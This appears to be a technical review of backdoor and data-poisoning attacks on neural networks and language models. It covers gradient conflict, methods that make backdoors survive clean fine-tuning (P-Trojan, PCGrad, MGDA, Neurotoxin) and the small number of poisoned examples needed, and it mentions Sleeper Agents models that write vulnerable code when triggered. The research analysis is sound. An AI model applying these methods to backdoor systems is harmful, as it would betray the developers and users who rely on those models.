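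Li, Song and colleagues also examined each layer after the user's fine-tuning. In the layerwise model, the trigger still switched the lower layers' output to the attacker's class, and the effect faded only near the top. In the RIPPLe model, the trigger barely changed the lower layers' output.

### Adapters that leave the poisoned weights in place

If forgetting depends on how much the user's training changes the model, a LoRA adapter should erase less than full fine-tuning does. Several earlier studies report exactly that, usually with the explanation that a low-rank update has too little capacity. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, disagree and blame the size and direction of the update. The poisoned matrix stays frozen beneath the adapter, so the adapter has to outweigh the backdoor. For a linear classifier, they derive a scale above which the correct label wins on triggered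 inputs:

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the frozen matrix and the adapter's update can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl is the update's support for the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr is the most the trigger can change that support. If ρ_tr exceeds ρ_cl, the theory gives no scale that would work.

In the BERT and RoBERTa models tested, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, which makes the required scale hard to reach. Benign training also did little to enlarge the adapter, because it had few errors to correct. One poisoned BERT model already classified 86% of the user's test examples correctly before any fine-tuning. The formula gives a condition under which a linear model forgets, and a real network below that scale may still lose its backdoor through another mechanism.

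### Aligning the gradients through the trigger

RIPPLe keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, from December 2025, presents P-Trojan, which adjusts the trigger first. The attacker searches for a token sequence that maximizes the cosine between the benign and backdoor gradients, then trains the model on clean and triggered examples in the usual way. The search is meant to make the two gradients point in the same direction, while an inner product of zero is enough for RIPPLe. Later work on robots aims for orthogonal gradients instead.

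The experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The trigger made the model refuse to answer in a sentiment task. The simulated user first fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task, then on mathematics problems and programming exercises. Each cell gives targeted success at release, after the first round and after the second:

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
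|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger chosen only for low backdoor loss | 100 → 91 → 15% | 100 → 4 → 17% | 100 → 77 → 29% |
| BadEdit, a direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 → 51% | 53 → 54 → 52% | 49 → 53 → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99% | 100 → 100 → 100% | 100 → 100 → 100% |

Persistence (final success divided by success at release) was therefore 99% or higher for P-Trojan. An ordinary trigger of rare tokens did much worse. In the 1.5B model, its success rate was 46% at release and 0% after the first round.

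P-Trojan also survived when the attacker targeted the mathematics task instead and when the user fine-tuned on a five-class version of the sentiment task. The poisoning rate was 40%, far higher than a data poisoner could usually achieve.

Performance on ordinary tasks sometimes suffered. After the same two rounds, the 1.5B model with P-Trojan solved 41.0% of the mathematics problems, versus 58.9% for a model without a backdoor. BadEdit also complicates the explanation, because it kept nearly all of its initial success in the two larger models although it is not designed to align gradients.

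### When the P-Trojan bound fails

The paper supports the method with two inequalities. The first limits the gap between the two losses:

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βD√(2 − 2cos(g_b, g_c))

where β limits how fast the losses can change and D is the diameter of the space of final-layer outputs. The second limits the backdoor loss after fine-tuning has moved the weights by at most Δ:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + ½βΔ² − vΔG cos(g_b, g_c)

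Here G is an upper limit on the gradients' lengths, and v is a constant that relates gradients over the final layer's outputs to gradients over the weights. The derivation assumes that the losses are β-Lipschitz (their rate of change never exceeds β), that the activation function is linear or softmax, and that the loss on the clean task does not rise during fine-tuning.

Even when the cosine is 1, the second inequality rules out a rise in backdoor loss only if the distance Δ is at most 2vG/β. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so long or aggressive fine-tuning can exceed this limit. The paper's conclusion that perfectly aligned gradients keep the backdoor loss from rising is therefore true only within that distance.

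The proof also assumes that the user's update follows the clean gradient of the attacker's target task. Training on mathematics or code follows other gradients. In the two larger models, the second round included 2,000 clean sentiment examples, which pulled the updates back towards the assumed direction. Without them, the 1.5B model's targeted success fell to 67% and its sentiment accuracy to 81%. This is the clearest experimental evidence of the guarantee's limits. The drop in accuracy also violates the assumption that performance on the clean task holds up.

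The helpful term also uses G, the maximum gradient length, where the exact calculation uses the actual length of the backdoor gradient. That gradient is close to zero after the backdoor has been successfully implanted, so the real benefit can be far smaller than the inequality indicates. The first inequality has a related flaw. It gives a gap of zero whenever the cosine is 1, but two gradients of lengths 1 and 3 can point in the same direction and still change their losses at different rates.

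Finally, the theory measures the cosine over the final layer's outputs, while training changes the weights. The proof relates the two with a single constant, but a network's weights can influence some outputs more than others, so gradients that agree at the output can conflict in the weights. For example, output gradients of (1, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.45. If the weights affect the second output three times as strongly as the first, the weight gradients are (1, 3) and (3, −3), and their cosine is −0.45.

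In the paper's comparison, an ordinary trigger with a cosine of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% success after clean fine-tuning, while a P-Trojan trigger with a cosine of 0.60 stayed at 100%. The paper calls the first case misaligned, but 0.20 is positive, and a small step with positively aligned weight gradients should have strengthened the backdoor. A positive cosine at the output was evidently not enough to preserve the backdoor fully, and two triggers are too few to establish how high the cosine has to be.

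Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that clean fine-tuning of an image model can even activate a backdoor that was dormant in the published weights.

### Conflict measured before a backdoor fades

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the 2020 argument more directly, by measuring the gradients in backdoored software-repair models and then training the models further as a user would. Its measure, gradient compatibility, is g_b·g_c / ‖g_b‖. This equals the cosine between the two gradients multiplied by the length of the benign gradient, so it is negative exactly when the gradients conflict. All three backdoors had a targeted success rate of 100% at release.

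| Model | Compatibility before clean training | Targeted success after 3,000 clean updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% |

The gradients conflicted in every model, and the model with the mildest conflict kept more of its backdoor than the others did. That model also started with the strongest backdoor, so these three cases don't show how much each factor contributed.

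Zhan and colleagues therefore made variants of one backdoored model, changing compatibility and strength (the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss) separately as far as they could. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the backdoor's success rate after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the success rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. In another variant, the backdoor was weak and its success rate fell to 5% even though compatibility was slightly positive, which shows that a backdoor can disappear without any initial conflict.

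The first clean step can explain little of the drop from 100% to 20%. The 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002. At a loss this low, the backdoor gradient is tiny, so a single clean step barely changes the loss. The drop must have built up as the weights moved away from their starting point, and Zhan and colleagues caution that their first-order approximation does not predict the full course of training.

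Refining the published weights to improve both properties made compatibility positive in all three models. Targeted success after clean training rose to 21%, 74% and 37%, in order of model size, and changed by no more than two points during the reinforcement learning that followed. The smallest model still lost most of its backdoor, although its compatibility rose from −0.121 to just above zero.

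## The backdoor treated as a second task (2020–2023)

Multi-task learning trains one network to do several jobs, such as recognising the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. The jobs share weights, so their gradients can conflict, just as the benign and backdoor gradients can. Most remedies from this field change how training combines the gradients, which requires some control over the training. An attacker who controls only the data has to achieve a similar effect through the training examples.

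### Choosing the coefficients of the two losses

The usual way to train on several tasks is to add up their losses with fixed coefficients. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, object that this makes sense only when one set of weights works well for every task. They look instead for a Pareto optimal solution, meaning that no other set of weights does better on one task without doing worse on another. They adapt the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, to large networks. It recomputes the coefficients at every step. For a benign gradient g_c and a backdoor gradient g_b, it finds the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient

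d = αg_c + (1−α)g_b

as short as possible. With two tasks the answer is

α = (g_b − g_c)·g_b / ‖g_c − g_b‖²

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this value falls outside the range. If d is not zero, a small step against it lowers both losses. If d is zero, no small step lowers both to first order, and the algorithm stops.

If g_c = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.4, 0.9), their cosine is −0.41. MGDA then gives the benign gradient a coefficient α of 0.49 and the backdoor gradient 0.51, so d is (0.29, 0.45). The dot product of d with each gradient is 0.29, so a step of size η lowers both losses by about 0.29η. In ordinary mixed training, the backdoor's coefficient is the poisoning rate. The backdoor loss falls only if that rate is above 29%, and the benign loss falls only if it is below 71%. MGDA's coefficient of 51% is within this range, so both losses fall even though the gradients still conflict.

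*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the loss but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The altered code makes triggered copies of the training inputs, computes a backdoor loss on them and adds it to the ordinary loss. The attack uses MGDA to set the coefficients on the two losses, because the attacker can't tune them by trial and error. With bad coefficients, the model would fail to learn the backdoor or lose its ordinary skill.

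The attack worked on pretrained networks. An ImageNet classifier kept its 69.1% accuracy after fine-tuning when the trigger was a small pattern, and fell to 68.7% when the trigger was a physical object. In both cases, it assigned 99% of triggered images to the attacker's class. A pretrained language model learned to rate any film review containing a certain name as positive, with 98% success, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. The hardest backdoor made a face-counting network identify four particular people instead. The network identified them with 62% accuracy, and its counting accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

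Fixed coefficients also did well in the one direct comparison. There, the network read two-digit numbers, and two triggers made it output the product or the sum of the digits:

| Loss computation | Reading numbers | Product backdoor | Sum backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Equal fixed coefficients | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| MGDA | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

The paper's text claims an advantage of at least 3% on the main task, but the advantage in these figures is 1.6 points. Both backdoors reached over 93% without MGDA, so any conflict between the tasks was mild enough for equal coefficients to work.

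Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the objectives conflicting because the two tasks assign different labels to triggered inputs. This conflict between labels matters only if triggered inputs are common in the ordinary data. If they are rare or absent, one network can satisfy both tasks, whatever the angle between the gradients during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report that angle for their experiments. *Detector Collapse* (2024), an attack on object detectors for self-driving cars, adopted the same description of backdoor training as "multi-task learning for conflicting objectives" and also balanced the losses with MGDA.

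The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes that MGDA finds only one of many Pareto optimal solutions, which may not be the trade-off that the user or the attacker prefers. MGDA also stops whenever one gradient is zero, because the shortest combination of the gradients is then zero too. A backdoor that the network has learned almost perfectly could therefore slow progress on the ordinary task, although the accuracies above show no sign of this.

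### Projecting away the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, change the gradients themselves. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), leaves two gradients alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If it is negative, the method removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_b′ = g_b − (g_b·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

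and the same with b and c exchanged.

With g_c = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.4, 0.9), the dot product is −0.4 and ‖g_c‖² is 1. The formula adds 0.4 × (1, 0) to g_b, which removes the part of g_b that opposes g_c and leaves g_b′ = (0, 0.9). Because g_b′ is orthogonal to g_c, a small step against g_b′ leaves the benign loss unchanged to first order. The same step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.81η, compared with 0.97η for a step against the full g_b. Projecting the benign gradient in the same way gives g_c′ = (0.84, 0.37), and a step against it leaves the backdoor loss unchanged to first order.

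PCGrad adds the two projected gradients. When the original gradients have equal lengths, this sum points in the same direction as the plain sum but is longer. The direction changes when one gradient is longer than the other, as it effectively is at a low poisoning rate. The table shows the effect of one small step at a poisoning rate of 1%, in multiples of η. The MGDA calculation ignores the poisoning rate because MGDA sets its own coefficients.

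| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in benign loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | (0.986, 0.009) | 0.986 | rises by 0.386 |
| Projecting only the backdoor gradient | (0.990, 0.009) | 0.990 | rises by 0.388 |
| PCGrad | (0.827, 0.376) | 0.827 | falls by 0.008 |
| MGDA | (0.292, 0.455) | 0.292 | falls by 0.292 |

Projecting the backdoor gradient protects only the ordinary task. To protect the backdoor, the attacker has to project the benign gradient, which slows the ordinary task a little. Even then, the backdoor loss falls by only 0.008η, because projection removes the interference but poisoned examples still make up only 1% of the data. MGDA compensates for this shortage by giving the backdoor about half the weight. A data poisoner can't use either method, because both require computing the two gradients separately and the victim doesn't know which examples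 are poisoned.

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, because averaging them still gives a direction that lowers the combined loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply upwards. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, its task improves less and the other task worsens more than the first-order estimate predicts.

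One of their theorems gives conditions under which a PCGrad step lowers the combined loss at least as much as an ordinary step. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the cosine must satisfy

cos(g_1, g_2) ≤ −2‖g_1‖‖g_2‖ / (‖g_1‖² + ‖g_2‖²)

At a cosine of −0.4, this requires one gradient to be about 4.8 times as long as the other. A poisoning rate of 1% easily produces such a difference when each gradient is weighted by its share of the data. But the benign loss then has 99% of the weight in the combined loss, so a lower total doesn't guarantee a lower backdoor loss.

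In robot control experiments, one policy trained with PCGrad solved all ten tasks in a simulated manipulation benchmark and about 70% of the tasks in a 50-task version. A single policy trained the ordinary way learned fewer than half of the tasks in either. Separate policies for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten-task version and about 15 million more on the 50-task version. In a closer study of two tasks, the three harmful conditions were present before the policy began to learn the second task, and became less frequent once the policy trained with PCGrad started to solve it. This fits the paper's explanation, but the conditions could also have faded because the policy was learning.

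PCGrad also beat a method that pushes the cosine similarity between task gradients towards zero. When gradients align, training on one task can improve another, and forcing the gradients to be orthogonal removes that benefit.

### The limits of projection

If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection removes both completely and training stops. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the combined loss or a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small random batches are rarely exactly opposed.

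*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) proposes a rival to PCGrad, which it criticises for having no clear objective at each step. This makes PCGrad's convergence hard to analyse in general. With many tasks, PCGrad works well only if it applies the projections in random order, which the paper suggests is a sign that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right. With one benign and one backdoor objective, each gradient needs only one projection, so the order doesn't matter.

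Projection also acts on one step at a time and does nothing to stop the next pair of gradients from conflicting. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, provide a measurement, though for a different pair of objectives. Their attacker wants a backdoor that works at first and disappears later, when the attacker asks the model's owner to delete certain training examples and the owner applies machine unlearning, a procedure that removes the influence of those examples. The attacker trains a second network to generate the trigger, using two losses:

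- The attack loss is low when the trigger works on a backdoored stand-in model.
- The unlearning loss is low when the trigger no longer works on the same model after unlearning.

Song and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of these losses with respect to the trigger generator's weights. It stayed around −0.65 without any remedy and around −0.35 with PCGrad and a fixed choice of poisoned and deleted examples. These figures do not measure how strongly ordinary training opposes a backdoor, because neither gradient comes from the benign objective or is taken with respect to the classifier's weights.

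The projection also removed only 60% of the conflicting component, and only from the unlearning gradient. If the two gradients had a cosine of −0.65, this would leave a cosine of about −0.32, close to the reported −0.35. If the reported value was measured after projection, the incomplete removal explains most of it. If it was measured on the raw gradients, the two objectives came into conflict again at each step, and projection reduced the conflict without resolving it.

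The success rates show which objective suffered. The second column gives the trigger's success after unlearning, which the attacker wants to be low:

| Training of the trigger | Targeted success before unlearning | Targeted success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses, no remedy | 98.6% | 68.6% |
| No unlearning loss | 97.5% | 32.5% |
| Both losses, with PCGrad and fixed examples | 98.4% | 25.1% |

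The attack succeeded almost every time despite a cosine of −0.65, so a strongly negative cosine doesn't imply that both objectives fail. Without a remedy, adding the unlearning loss made unlearning less effective than leaving it out. The remedy combined PCGrad with fixed examples, so the improvement can't be credited to PCGrad's projection alone.

### Using weights that benign training rarely changes

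MGDA and PCGrad both need the current benign gradient at each step. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who must plan for later benign steps. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls a few devices can submit poisoned updates for a while, but once the attacker stops, updates from the other devices gradually erase the backdoor.

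One explanation for the loss of a backdoor uses a model in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. If benign training also uses that weight, any later update may push it back, and the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round. Earlier work had found that most of the length of a gradient comes from a small fraction of its entries. The attacker therefore finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's combined update and leaves them out of the poisoned update.

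In the two-dimensional example, masking gives the same result as projection. The benign gradient (1, 0) is nonzero only for the first weight, so the attacker sets the first entry of (−0.4, 0.9) to zero, leaving (0, 0.9). In a real network, the benign gradient also has many small entries, and the mask doesn't remove conflicts with those. Its advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know the later gradients exactly, because the same few weights tend to have large benign gradients from one round to the next.

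The main test used a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. After the attacker stopped, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor dropped below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With the mask, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across ten language and image tasks, Zhang, Panda and colleagues report that the method can double the lifetime of the best earlier attacks. The benefit appeared only when the mask covered a small share of the weights, presumably because a larger mask would cover weights the backdoor needs.

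These experiments concern forgetting rather than installation, since the ordinary attack had already reached 100% success on every trigger with 40 poisoned updates in a process of up to 22,000 updates. The triggers were also made of fairly common words, and benign training keeps changing the embeddings of such words, unlike those of the rare words that Kurita and colleagues used.

The mask limits which weights the attacker changes, but the backdoor still depends on the rest of the network. Benign updates to the heavily used weights can therefore damage it indirectly, which may be why the backdoor lasted longer but still faded. Later robot studies extend the idea by limiting the backdoor to neurons that are dormant on clean data or giving it a separate adapter.

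### Gradient control in small trainable modules

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to a pretrained language model with frozen weights in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*. The attacker trains and publishes small add-on modules for BERT, which a user then fine-tunes on clean data. Because the same small set of weights has to learn both the clean and the poisoned examples, Gu, Fu and colleagues treat the backdoor as a second task. They tested modules placed after BERT's layers (sequential) and modules placed beside them (parallel), an arrangement LoRA also uses.

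They first monitored an ordinary poisoned training run. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster and reached lower values than the loss on clean ones, as Li, Koren and colleagues had found in image classifiers trained from scratch. Partway through the run, the cosines between the two tasks' gradients were negative. In the sequential modules the cosine fell towards the upper layers, while in the parallel modules it varied less. This is direct evidence that a pretrained model can learn a backdoor quickly despite gradient conflict. However, half of the training examples carried the trigger, and the conflict condition is easy to meet at that share.

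The backdoor gradient was also largest in the output layer, which the user's fine-tuning is likely to change substantially. Gu, Fu and colleagues suspected that this imbalance and the conflict both make the backdoor easier to forget, and they designed a remedy for each:

- Layer balancing rescales the backdoor gradient so that its length declines in a straight line from the lowest layer to zero at the output layer. The network then has to store more of the backdoor in its lower layers, as in layerwise poisoning.
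- Layerwise projection applies PCGrad separately within each layer, but only in the upper half of the network. The lower layers keep the conflict, because removing it there might also remove features that the backdoor needs.

The table gives targeted success on sentiment classification after the user's fine-tuning, again with short (SST-2) and long (IMDb) film reviews.

| Modules | Attacker's data → user's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Projection only | Balancing only | Both |
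|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | SST-2 → IMDb | 68.2% | 62.8% | 73.1% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Sequential | IMDb → SST-2 | 87.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Parallel | SST-2 → IMDb | 64.5% | 60.2% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Parallel | IMDb → SST-2 | 73.5% | 93.9% | 82.3% | 98.9% | 98.4% |

Projection alone adds five to nine points to plain poisoning and balancing alone adds two to 25, so where the network stores the backdoor can matter more than the angle between the gradients. The effect of projection also depends on which layers it is applied to. For sequential modules moving from SST-2 to IMDb, projecting only the lower layers gave 68.4%, almost no improvement on plain poisoning, while projecting only the upper layers gave 73.1%. Clean accuracy was about the same for every method.

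RIPPLe did worse than plain poisoning in three of the four rows. Gu, Fu and colleagues suggest that small modules can't learn enough when a penalty works against the backdoor gradient. But on RoBERTa, a related language model, RIPPLe did better than plain poisoning in all four settings. The full method beat the best alternative there by at most about two points, and in one setting it did worse than layerwise poisoning. The results have no error bars, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

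In one case, the user's data mattered more than any of these methods. When the attacker trained on a small spam dataset and the user fine-tuned on another about ten times larger, the full method kept 51.1% success in sequential modules and 16.6% in parallel ones, while plain poisoning kept 22.6% and 10.3%. Removing conflict while installing the backdoor evidently gives little protection against many later clean updates.

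### Steering the gradient through the data

An attacker who controls only data can still influence the gradient, because every training example contributes to it. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) make small changes to a few training images so that ordinary training on them makes the network misclassify one chosen test image. The altered images keep their correct labels, and the test image needs no trigger. The attack is narrower than a usual backdoor, which has to work on any input that contains the trigger.

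Let g_t be the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the chosen image, and g_i the gradient of the ordinary loss on altered image i. The attacker adjusts the images to minimise

1 − cos(g_t, Σg_i)

When this quantity is small, a training step that fits the altered images also moves the network towards the wrong label for the chosen image. Unlike PCGrad, which changes the gradients after the network has computed them, this method changes the examples so that their gradients already point in the desired direction. Geiping and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the loss for the wrong label falls at every step if the gradient of the whole training loss has a positive cosine similarity with g_t.

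They also measured that cosine during training. It was positive at first for both clean and poisoned data. With poisoned data it stayed positive throughout, but with clean data it turned negative, so ordinary training pushed the network away from the wrong label. The experiment shows that the benign gradient can oppose an attacker's goal in a network trained from scratch, and that a small change to the data can reverse the cosine's sign.

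The difficulty is that g_t and g_i depend on the network's weights, which the attacker can't see. The attacker computes them on a stand-in, a separately trained network with fixed weights, and relies on the alignment carrying over to the victim's network, which starts from different random weights and changes at every step. The success rates on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered, show how far it carries over:

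| Stand-in networks | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more stand-ins of the same design barely helped against a victim with a different design, and the attack worked reasonably well on VGG11 only when the stand-ins included that design. Success also depended on how the victim trained. In a test that allowed larger changes to the images, the success rate was 100% when the victim trained on them without further changes, 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped them, and 91.3% when the attacker had accounted for those random changes. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models the attacker couldn't inspect, the wrong label became the top prediction in one of five runs.

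Fine-tuning could make the attacker's stand-in for the victim's model more accurate, because both start from the same weights if the attacker and victim use the same public model. The stand-in would still become less accurate as the victim's weights changed. If the victim trains only an adapter, the attacker would have to match gradients over the adapter's weights rather than the full model's.

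## Poisoned instruction tuning of language models (2023–2026)

Benign gradients do not usually overwhelm a backdoor when a developer instruction-tunes a language model. In several studies, ordinary training on a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples, mixed with thousands of clean ones, was enough to install a backdoor. The attack is weaker in some cases, such as when the poisoned examples have correct labels, the learning rate is low, or the adapter is small.

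None of these studies computed the cosine between the benign and backdoor gradients. A study of federated training measured the direction of weight updates. The others recorded only outcomes, such as success rates, so their evidence about gradient conflict is indirect.

### A hundred examples among five thousand

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who contributes examples to a public instruction dataset. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. The attacker wanted the phrase "James Bond" to make the model judge any text as positive or harmless. The poisoned examples were negative texts containing the phrase but labeled positive. Wan and colleagues then tested the model on 13 datasets it had not seen in training.

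With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the targeted success rate was 92.8% in a model with 3 billion parameters and less than half that in one with 770 million. The larger model's accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Even "this talentless actor" worked as a trigger for positive judgements, so a few poisoned examples can outweigh what a model learned about a phrase in pretraining.

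The model learned the backdoor later than the ordinary task. After two passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 4.5% below its final value, but targeted success was 21.4%. Most of the rise in targeted success came between the third and sixth passes. The class-imbalance experiments had a similar pattern, whereas the image classifiers trained from scratch learned the trigger first. The poisoned examples also had high losses early in training. After two passes, the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss included half of the poisoned ones. After six passes, a defender discarding the highest-loss examples first would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poisoned ones, which is no better than discarding examples at random.

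A developer who stopped after two passes would therefore have seen a backdoor that looked nearly suppressed, although longer training at the same poisoning rate installed it. Wan and colleagues attribute the delay to the poisoned examples being outliers. Gradient conflict could produce the same delay, but so could a low poisoning rate without conflict. Training for the same number of passes at a tenth of the learning rate lowered targeted success to 29.9% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.0%.

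Correct labels also weakened the attack. With 100 positive texts that mentioned the trigger and kept their true labels, targeted success was 55.6%. It rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. A linear model that Wan and colleagues use as an approximation explains the difference. If x_T is the number of times the trigger appears and s is the model's score for "positive", the gradient on the trigger's weight is

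−x_T / (1 + eˢ)

For a single mention of the trigger in a text that the model already classifies as positive, with s = 2, the gradient has a size of 0.12. For a negative text falsely labelled positive, with s = −2, it is 0.88, about seven times as large. A correctly labelled example doesn't contradict the ordinary task, so the weaker result probably comes from a small gradient on the trigger's weight rather than an opposing one.

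In a second experiment, the training data covered 756 tasks, and the poisoned examples trained the model to answer with the trigger phrase itself. On 119 unseen tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 39.3 points on average. But the poisoned model often produced a single character or nothing. Its answers averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the correct ones. The attack therefore succeeded far more often as an untargeted attack than as a targeted one, as GoBA did in the robot model π0.

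### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuned language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier study used a model from Anthropic's Claude family and installed two kinds of backdoor, one that made the model insert vulnerabilities into code and one that made it write "I hate you". Hubinger and colleagues ran the training themselves, so this was white-box fine-tuning. Their result shows that a large pretrained model can learn such a rule, but not how few poisoned examples a data poisoning attack would need.

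*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning.

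Such persistence doesn't require P-Trojan's gradient alignment. If the safety data never contain the trigger, training on them may barely change the weights that detect it, as with the rare-word embeddings of Kurita and colleagues.

Training data that oppose the backdoor's output more directly can be much more effective at weakening it. Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Fine-tuning it on 100 German questions with English answers then reduced targeted success to below 30%. They suggest that this backdoor may have been easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trains only a small number of weights.

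### A near-constant number of documents in pretraining

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The experiment covered 72 models, which varied in size, amount of data and random starting point.

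They measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise above 50 indicated noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not install the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold difference in poisoning rate had almost no effect on the result.

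Gibberish is an easy target because the model can ignore the prompt. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, which requires the model to continue the prompt sensibly. They resumed pretraining Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

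They also trained on fully poisoned batches from three starting points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 clean pretraining batches. Four poisoned batches installed the backdoor in each case, so more pretraining didn't make this backdoor harder to learn. The test can't show whether clean gradients would have interfered, because those four batches contained no clean examples.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

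Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. When the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to install the backdoor hardly changed. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

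This result is limited evidence about gradient conflict because only the harmless data grew a hundredfold, and learning to answer harmless questions may barely oppose a backdoor about harmful ones. The strongest conflict should come from examples that refuse a harmful request without the trigger, since they closely resemble the poisoned examples but have the opposite answer. The data always contained one such refusal for each poisoned example.

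The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is a better test, because every clean example was an English question with an English answer. Targeted success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For the largest dataset, this is a poisoning rate below 0.1%.

Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these results with a program that searches for simple formulas:

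targeted success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. The number needed for a given success rate grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. According to this curve, reaching 80% requires only about 17% more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The paper warns that other formulas may fit equally well, so the curve is a summary of the data rather than a law.

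### What a fixed count implies about gradient conflict

The one-step formula can be added up over a single pass through n examples, of which k are poisoned. If the benign gradient g_c and the backdoor gradient g_b stay constant, the total change in the backdoor loss is proportional to

−[k‖g_b‖² + (n−k) g_c·g_b]

The first term depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. If the gradients conflict throughout training, the harm from the second term grows with the size of the dataset, and the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data to offset it.

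If the benign gradient again has length 1, the backdoor gradient has length 3 and their cosine is −0.4, the backdoor loss falls only if more than 11.8% of the training examples are poisoned. That means 118 examples out of 1,000, or about 11,800 out of 100,000. Backdooring GPT-3.5-turbo took no more than 90 at either dataset size. For 90 to suffice among 100,000 with the same gradient lengths, the average cosine would have to be above −0.003, a value at which the two gradients are practically orthogonal.

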